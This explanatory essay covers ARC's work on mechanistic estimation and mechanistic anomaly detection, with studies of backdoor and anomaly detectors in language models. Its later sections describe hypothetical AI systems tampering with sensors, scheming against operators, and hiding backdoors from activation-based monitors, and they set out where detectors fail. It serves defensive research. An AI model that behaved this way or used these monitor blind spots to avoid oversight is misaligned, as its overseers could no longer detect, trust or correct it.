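Since 2025, ARC has worked mainly on a related idea, the matching sampling principle, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) introduced. We normally estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. According to the principle, a "mechanistic" estimator, which works from the network's internal structure, can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. For a trained network, the estimator may also need advice about what the network has learned.

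Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities and get 10^-18. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three rates, but we would need about 10^18 to see a catastrophe.

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its 2026 essay gives a working rule, which is never to assume that behaviour we haven't examined resembles behaviour we have. The essay applies the rule to the question of whether numbers up to 2^30 more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose we count +1 for even and -1 for odd, and the total for the 1,000 numbers we check is 40. Sampling would estimate an average of 40/1,000 = 0.04 over the whole range. The mechanistic estimate starts from the guess that the two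 cases balance and corrects it only for the numbers we have checked, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

If numbers of one kind were 4% ahead, this estimate would be badly wrong, but ARC would expect some argument to explain the failure and serve as advice. The estimate is in fact good, because the Riemann hypothesis implies that the total grows only slightly faster than the square root of the range.

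A failed estimate can therefore be evidence of structure. In the example with three conditions, suppose we run the network on 10 million inputs and see one catastrophe. If the estimate of 10^-18 were right, that would happen with probability 10^-11, so we should look for something that makes the conditions occur together, such as a trigger that sets off all three. But we noticed the failure only because we saw a catastrophe. If the trigger appeared in one input in 10^15, the estimate would be a thousand times too low, and 10 million samples would almost certainly contain no catastrophe.

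An estimator of this kind would also give us an e-test for whole networks, though ARC doesn't describe it that way. Suppose its average squared error over random networks is s². The squared error for one network, divided by s², then averages 1 over random networks, as an e-test requires. If we know a network's true average output and the estimate is wrong by 1,000s, this ratio is a million, so the network scores about 20 bits. We can tell from the score that the network has structure the estimator doesn't account for, but not what that structure is.

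ARC has made the most progress with random systems, which need no advice. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) reports estimates for simple networks with random weights. These estimates don't require running the network, and they are more accurate than sampling when the network is wide. Hilton compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, training, to be much harder. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas, which also have no learned parameters.

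For trained networks, somebody has to supply the advice, which is an explanation of the network. Neyman's best guess in 2025 was that this explanation would look something like a model of the distribution of the network's activations. It would include facts the network had learned from its data, such as the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Neyman and colleagues expect explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would have to read them.

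ARC also hoped to replace the word "mechanistic" with an exact criterion. It conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, meaning that its squared errors add up to a finite total as it does more work. Sampling has no finite total, because its squared error after t samples is proportional to 1/t and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. If the conjecture had been true, researchers could have searched for estimators with a finite total and hoped that these would be mechanistic.

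On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator queries its input. They verified the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean. It also makes the main version of the conjecture very likely false. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because that principle only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. The finite total would have been an imperfect substitute for the principle anyway, because some estimators that aren't mechanistic also beat sampling by this measure. Hilton and colleagues call the result only a small setback for ARC's overall agenda, but a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal substitute for the principle.

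## Whether an atypical internal state means a different reason

A randomness test can show that a model's activation record is atypical of trusted runs. Mechanistic anomaly detection asks whether the model reached its output for a different reason. An atypical record answers that question only if all of the following hold:

- The trusted runs share a mechanism, or use one of a few that we know about.
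- A run that uses a different mechanism leaves an atypical internal record.
- Some test that we can actually run gives that record a high score.
- Few harmless runs score as high.

If trusted runs share no mechanism, or if a new mechanism leaves no trace we can test for, the detector will miss anomalies. If harmless runs often score highly, most of its alarms will be false.

### Primes and impostors

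ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses number theory to show how the same output can occur for two different reasons. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. We pick a random number a below n, divide a^n by n, and pass n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but Carmichael numbers, which aren't prime, also pass for every a.

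A number passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p - 1 divides n - 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The smallest Carmichael number, 561, meets it because 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, and 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. ARC compares passing the test to cameras showing smiling people. Primes correspond to people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers to tampered cameras.

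We can calculate how atypical the impostors are. *The Carmichael numbers up to 10^18* (Pinch) counts 8,241 Carmichael numbers below 10^12, compared with 37,607,912,018 primes. If P picks at random from all the numbers in that range that pass for every a, it picks a Carmichael number about once in 4.56 million draws, so a Carmichael number is atypical by about 22 bits. *Advances in Tabulating Carmichael Numbers* (Shallue and Webster, 2024) extends the count to 10^22, where the figure is about 42 bits.

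| Numbers below | Carmichael numbers | Primes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 1 | 168 | 7 |
| 10^12 | 8,241 | 37.6 billion | 22 |
| 10^18 | 1,401,644 | 24.7 million billion | 34 |
| 10^22 | 49,679,870 | 201 billion billion | 42 |

As with any test in the pool, we subtract the length of the test's name. If "not prime" takes ten bits to name, 12 bits remain for numbers below 10^12 and 32 for numbers below 10^22.

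However, a high score doesn't single out the numbers that pass for the unusual reason. A Mersenne prime is a prime that is one less than a power of 2, such as 7 or 31. Only eight of them are below 10^12, so being one is worth about 32 bits, ten more than being a Carmichael number. Mersenne primes are therefore more atypical under P than the impostors, yet they pass the Fermat test for the same reason as every other prime. (This comparison is an inference and does not come from ARC.)

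To separate the two cases, we have to know which features of a number matter to the Fermat test (its factors). In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) makes a similar point about neural networks. Simple outlier detection treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that appears only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three. ARC hoped to find the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data, and then look for outliers in those features.

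We also can't infer from the rarity of impostors under P how often they will turn up once somebody searches for them. Suppose we ask an AI system for a prime below 10^12 that is a multiple of 3, and it checks its answers with the Fermat test. The only such prime is 3, but Pinch counted 61 Carmichael numbers in that range that are multiples of 3, so 61 of the 62 numbers that pass are impostors. Similarly, ARC worries that an AI system searching for actions that look good could end up tampering with its sensors if tampering is easier than doing the job.

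### Is there always a fast test?

The Rabin-Miller test is a fast test for primes that looks at the steps before the final answer. For n = 561 and a = 2, dividing 2^560 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would for a prime, and so does dividing 2^280. But 2^140 leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave 1 or 560 could have squares that leave 1, so 561 isn't prime. For any odd number that isn't prime, the test detects this with at least three quarters of the choices of a, so the probability that it fails with 20 random choices is at most 2^-40.

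A common way to compute a^n is to square repeatedly while reading the binary digits of n from left to right. When the ordinary Fermat test is run on 561 with base 2, this procedure computes 2^140 mod 561, which is 67. A full record of the test therefore already contains a number that shows 561 is composite. But 67 doesn't look strange unless we know to square it, and it never appears if the program reads the digits from right to left.

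ARC's preferred plan was to show that an efficient test exists whenever two mechanisms are different enough. It had found no counterexample, meaning a function that can give the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms, with no known efficient way to tell which one was at work. Even so, the post puts the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would apply to every circuit, including those that arise in number theory and physics, and few claims that broad turn out to be true. It is also hard to look for counterexamples without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". (Pseudorandom strings aren't obviously counterexamples, because they differ from random strings in how somebody made them, not in how a later computation uses them.)

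Even if a test always exists, we may not be able to find it. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found efficient tests that also reject Carmichael numbers. Automatically turning the Fermat test into one of these stronger tests would have required discovering something new about primes. ARC's best hope is that the stronger test might have a short description in terms of the weaker one, such as a list of which parts to randomise.

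If some mechanisms are indistinguishable, most other approaches to sensor tampering fail too. We couldn't train a model to report tampering honestly, because training can't teach a distinction that no efficient algorithm can make. One of ARC's alternatives is to make sensors so secure that doing the job is easier than faking it. ARC would rather not rely on this, because the most capable AI systems might then all "want" to tamper and be held back only by the balance of physical power.

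### Several circuits for one task

We know the two mechanisms in the number example, but it isn't clear that a task in a neural network has one mechanism at all.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that can still do the task when the other connections contribute nothing. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

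The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every sentence right. They shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes. Over 20 such searches, the circuits averaged more than 99% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that no component is indispensable, but some of their results point to a small common core. Three connections alone get 86.7% of the sentences right. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely changes its accuracy, but removing any two cuts it from 100% to about 31%. The researchers found accurate circuits without these three only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

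Having several circuits matters little to a test of the whole activation record, since they are all present in every run. It matters more to ARC's approach, which checks whether an explanation of the trusted runs still holds for a new input. An explanation based on one circuit might fail on that input while another, equally good on the trusted data, still holds. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* suggests flagging an input if we can find any explanation that works on the trusted data but not on that input. This would catch more anomalies, but it is another case of running many tests, so with 20 equally weighted explanations we would have to subtract about 4.3 bits from each score.

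Networks that behave alike can also work differently. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of a small language model, Pythia-160m, differing only in random seed. They ran each model on two prompts with different answers, copied the outputs of a few attention heads (components that move information between words) from one prompt's run into the other's, and checked whether the answer changed to match. The models were between 91% and 99% accurate on the type of sentence Chen and colleagues used. To carry the answer at least 90% of the time, two models needed one head, four needed two heads and three needed three heads. In the remaining model, the smallest set that the search found had five heads.

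The mechanism can also change during training without affecting performance. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the smallest set of heads changed size twelve times between checkpoints. A monitor would therefore need new trusted runs after each model update, even if test results stayed the same.

Some of this variation comes from the 90% threshold. If the success rate of the best pair of heads falls from 90.1% to 89.9%, the circuit grows from two heads to three, although hardly anything in the network has changed. He and colleagues therefore test exact claims, such as "some set of at most two heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts". They measure how well an average over all possible mechanisms fits the data, and divide this by the fit of the best mechanism that would make the claim false. They accept the claim once this ratio reaches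 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. The ratio is the value of an e-test, so they can stop testing as soon as they have enough evidence.

They certified 220 of 223 such claims about seven larger language models, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. When they instead estimated the success rate from 100 prompts, they accepted, 38% of the time, claims that were false by half a percentage point.

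A statement about mechanism can therefore be precise and testable, but it covers many prompts at once, while an anomaly detector has to assess each run separately. If two heads carry the answer on 91% of prompts, something else may be carrying it on the other 9%, and we can't tell from the certificate which prompts those are.

### Nanobots and schemers

Even if we can define the mechanism behind the trusted runs, a harmless run may depart from it. In the vault example, suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. No trusted run involved nanobots, so it is unclear whether the cameras show the diamond "for the usual reason".

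A former ARC researcher came up with this case and doubts that any definition would classify it as normal and camera tampering as anomalous. Others at ARC agree that a detector based only on examples would sometimes raise false alarms, but they expect this only in outlandish situations. The former researcher thinks an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough to cause one. It is hard to tell who is right without an algorithm to examine.

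The limit on false alarms doesn't help, because it covers only runs drawn from P. If one run in 1,000 is a harmless novelty that scores above 40 bits, a billion runs will produce about a million false alarms.

A scheming model, meaning a deceptively aligned, power-seeking one, presents the opposite problem. When it eventually acts against its operators, it is arguably acting for the same reason as always, which is to best serve its long-term aim. It may also have taken small subversive actions during training that nobody noticed, in which case the trusted runs already include examples of the behaviour we want to flag.

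Erik describes a takeover attempt differently, saying that an essential part of the explanation for the AI's behaviour is that it now thinks it can succeed, which it never thought during training. Both descriptions seem correct, but Erik's is more detailed. If some units in the network represent whether a takeover would succeed, and they take a value that no trusted run produced, a test could flag the run whatever we call the motive. But at this level of detail, the nanobot defence is new as well. If we describe reasons in enough detail to make every betrayal count as new, many harmless runs will also count as new.

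ARC often avoids this problem by considering a case where the definition is clear. Suppose we have a slow model that we trust and have trained a faster one to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, and the detector has to find it without taking much longer than the fast model.

Detection may still be very hard. The former researcher's example is a fast model that plays chess well and a slow one that searches every possible continuation, which takes exponential time. If the fast model deliberately plays a bad move, it is hard to see which of its activations we could compare to which parts of the search.

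### Half a cover-up

ARC's proposal for separating tampering from harmless novelty relies on the fact that tampering looks wrong when it is only half done. Suppose a model predicts what each camera will show if an AI carries out a list of actions. If the AI is honestly guarding the diamond and we delete half its actions, a robber may get away with the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the AI is planning to steal the diamond and tamper with two cameras, deleting one act of tampering leaves one camera showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. We would therefore flag a plan if some subset of its actions leads to contradictory pictures.

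We may not need to try all of the roughly 10^30 subsets of a list of 100 actions. If we keep each action with probability 1/2, exactly one of the two acts of tampering survives half the time. The chance that twenty random subsets would all fail to expose the plan is then about one in a million.

This calculation assumes that the AI tampers with each camera separately and that the theft still happens. If the AI hires somebody to tamper with both cameras, deleting that action removes all the tampering at once, and the pictures never conflict. We could instead try deleting parts of the explanation, such as the fact that the hired person will alter the second camera. But the explanation for an honest plan includes things like the fact that gravity is constant, and nobody knows what the cameras ought to show if we delete that.

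The method can also flag an honest plan. Suppose it is the robber who wants to tamper with both cameras, and the AI defends the cameras as well as the diamond. If we delete its defence of the diamond and one camera, the robber takes the diamond and the two cameras disagree. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution.

### Alice, Bob and harder questions

Experiments on language models give some evidence about whether different reasons leave detectable traces. Johnston and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob". The tasks included doing arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a text and answering questions about city populations.

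The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with new names of both types. Even the normal test runs were therefore somewhat unfamiliar, which makes the experiment more realistic than one where only the anomalies are new.

Some detectors used the activations in each layer, others used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer, and others used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are mostly inactive. Johnston and colleagues then scored each run by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted runs, by how isolated it was compared with its nearest neighbours, or by a similar measure.

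With activations and the nearest-neighbour method, the average AUROC was 0.846 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. A detector that rephrased the question and measured how much the answer shifted scored 0.506 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. Detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test runs did better, reaching 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. But results varied greatly between tasks, as these averages over all the detectors show:

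| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Using several detectors would not necessarily solve this, because they tended to fail on the same tasks. The results of the two main activation-based methods correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detectors based on the effects of attention heads were more independent, but simply combining them with activation-based detectors did not improve results.

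Some results suggest that a different reason can be detected in a model's internal state even when the output is the same. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 on questions where they would disagree.

Two other results show that detectable internal differences and different reasons for an answer don't always occur together. On the sentiment task, the models learned to treat Alice and Bob very differently, but most detectors did no better than guessing. On modular addition, Mistral barely learned to treat them differently, yet the detectors' average AUROC was 0.878. They presumably detected some internal difference between the two groups of names that had little effect on the answers.

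These AUROC scores don't guarantee any limit on false alarms. Conformal p-values would if the normal test runs were exchangeable with the trusted ones, but they aren't, because of the harder questions and new names.

A detector with a seemingly high AUROC may also catch few anomalies at a strict threshold. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous runs follow bell curves with the same spread. With an AUROC of 0.85, a detector that flags 1% of normal runs catches about 19% of anomalous ones. At level 20, where it is allowed to flag about one normal run in a million, it catches only about one anomaly in 2,000. Johnston and colleagues think these methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

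### Testing the weights instead

A more recent detector, from Keenan and colleagues, checks whether small changes to the weights affect the loss on a new input and on trusted inputs together, rather than looking for strange activations. It also works on language models. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, including in models trained to keep their activations looking normal, training that can defeat activation-based detectors. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about 3% at level 20, where the false-alarm rate is about one in a million.

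Keenan and colleagues explain the results by the geometry of the loss. Changing the weights in some directions quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, while changing them in other directions, called flat directions, hardly affects it. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact must depend mainly on flat directions, so the loss on inputs that trigger it varies largely independently of the loss on trusted inputs.

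This gives "same mechanism" a more concrete meaning, that two outputs depend on the weights in the same way. But the explanation applies only if the anomaly uses parts of the model that normal runs don't need. A scheming model might plan a betrayal with the same abilities it uses for ordinary work, and the method might then detect nothing unusual.

In early tests, the method also detected unfamiliar images and images altered to fool the classifier. Keenan and colleagues count this as a success, but some unfamiliar images are harmless novelties, like the nanobot defence. More encouragingly, when they mapped the correlations between inputs for one classifier, the backdoored, altered and unfamiliar images formed separate clusters. A monitor might therefore sort its alarms by type, although somebody would still have to decide which types are harmful.

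### No precise conjecture yet

Erik accepts that what counts as a mechanistic anomaly depends on intuitive judgements. The post suggests building a standard collection of examples and looking for methods that work on all of them. But the examples for which we know the right answer may all be poor stand-ins for real cases.

ARC wanted an exact theory, but its 2026 essay says that nobody had found a precise conjecture. The essay's author "can't even begin to articulate" how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. The essay lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan, although it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high reward in ways that the designers didn't intend). Many of the author's colleagues still think it is possible, but they are first trying to explain why trained models get a low loss.
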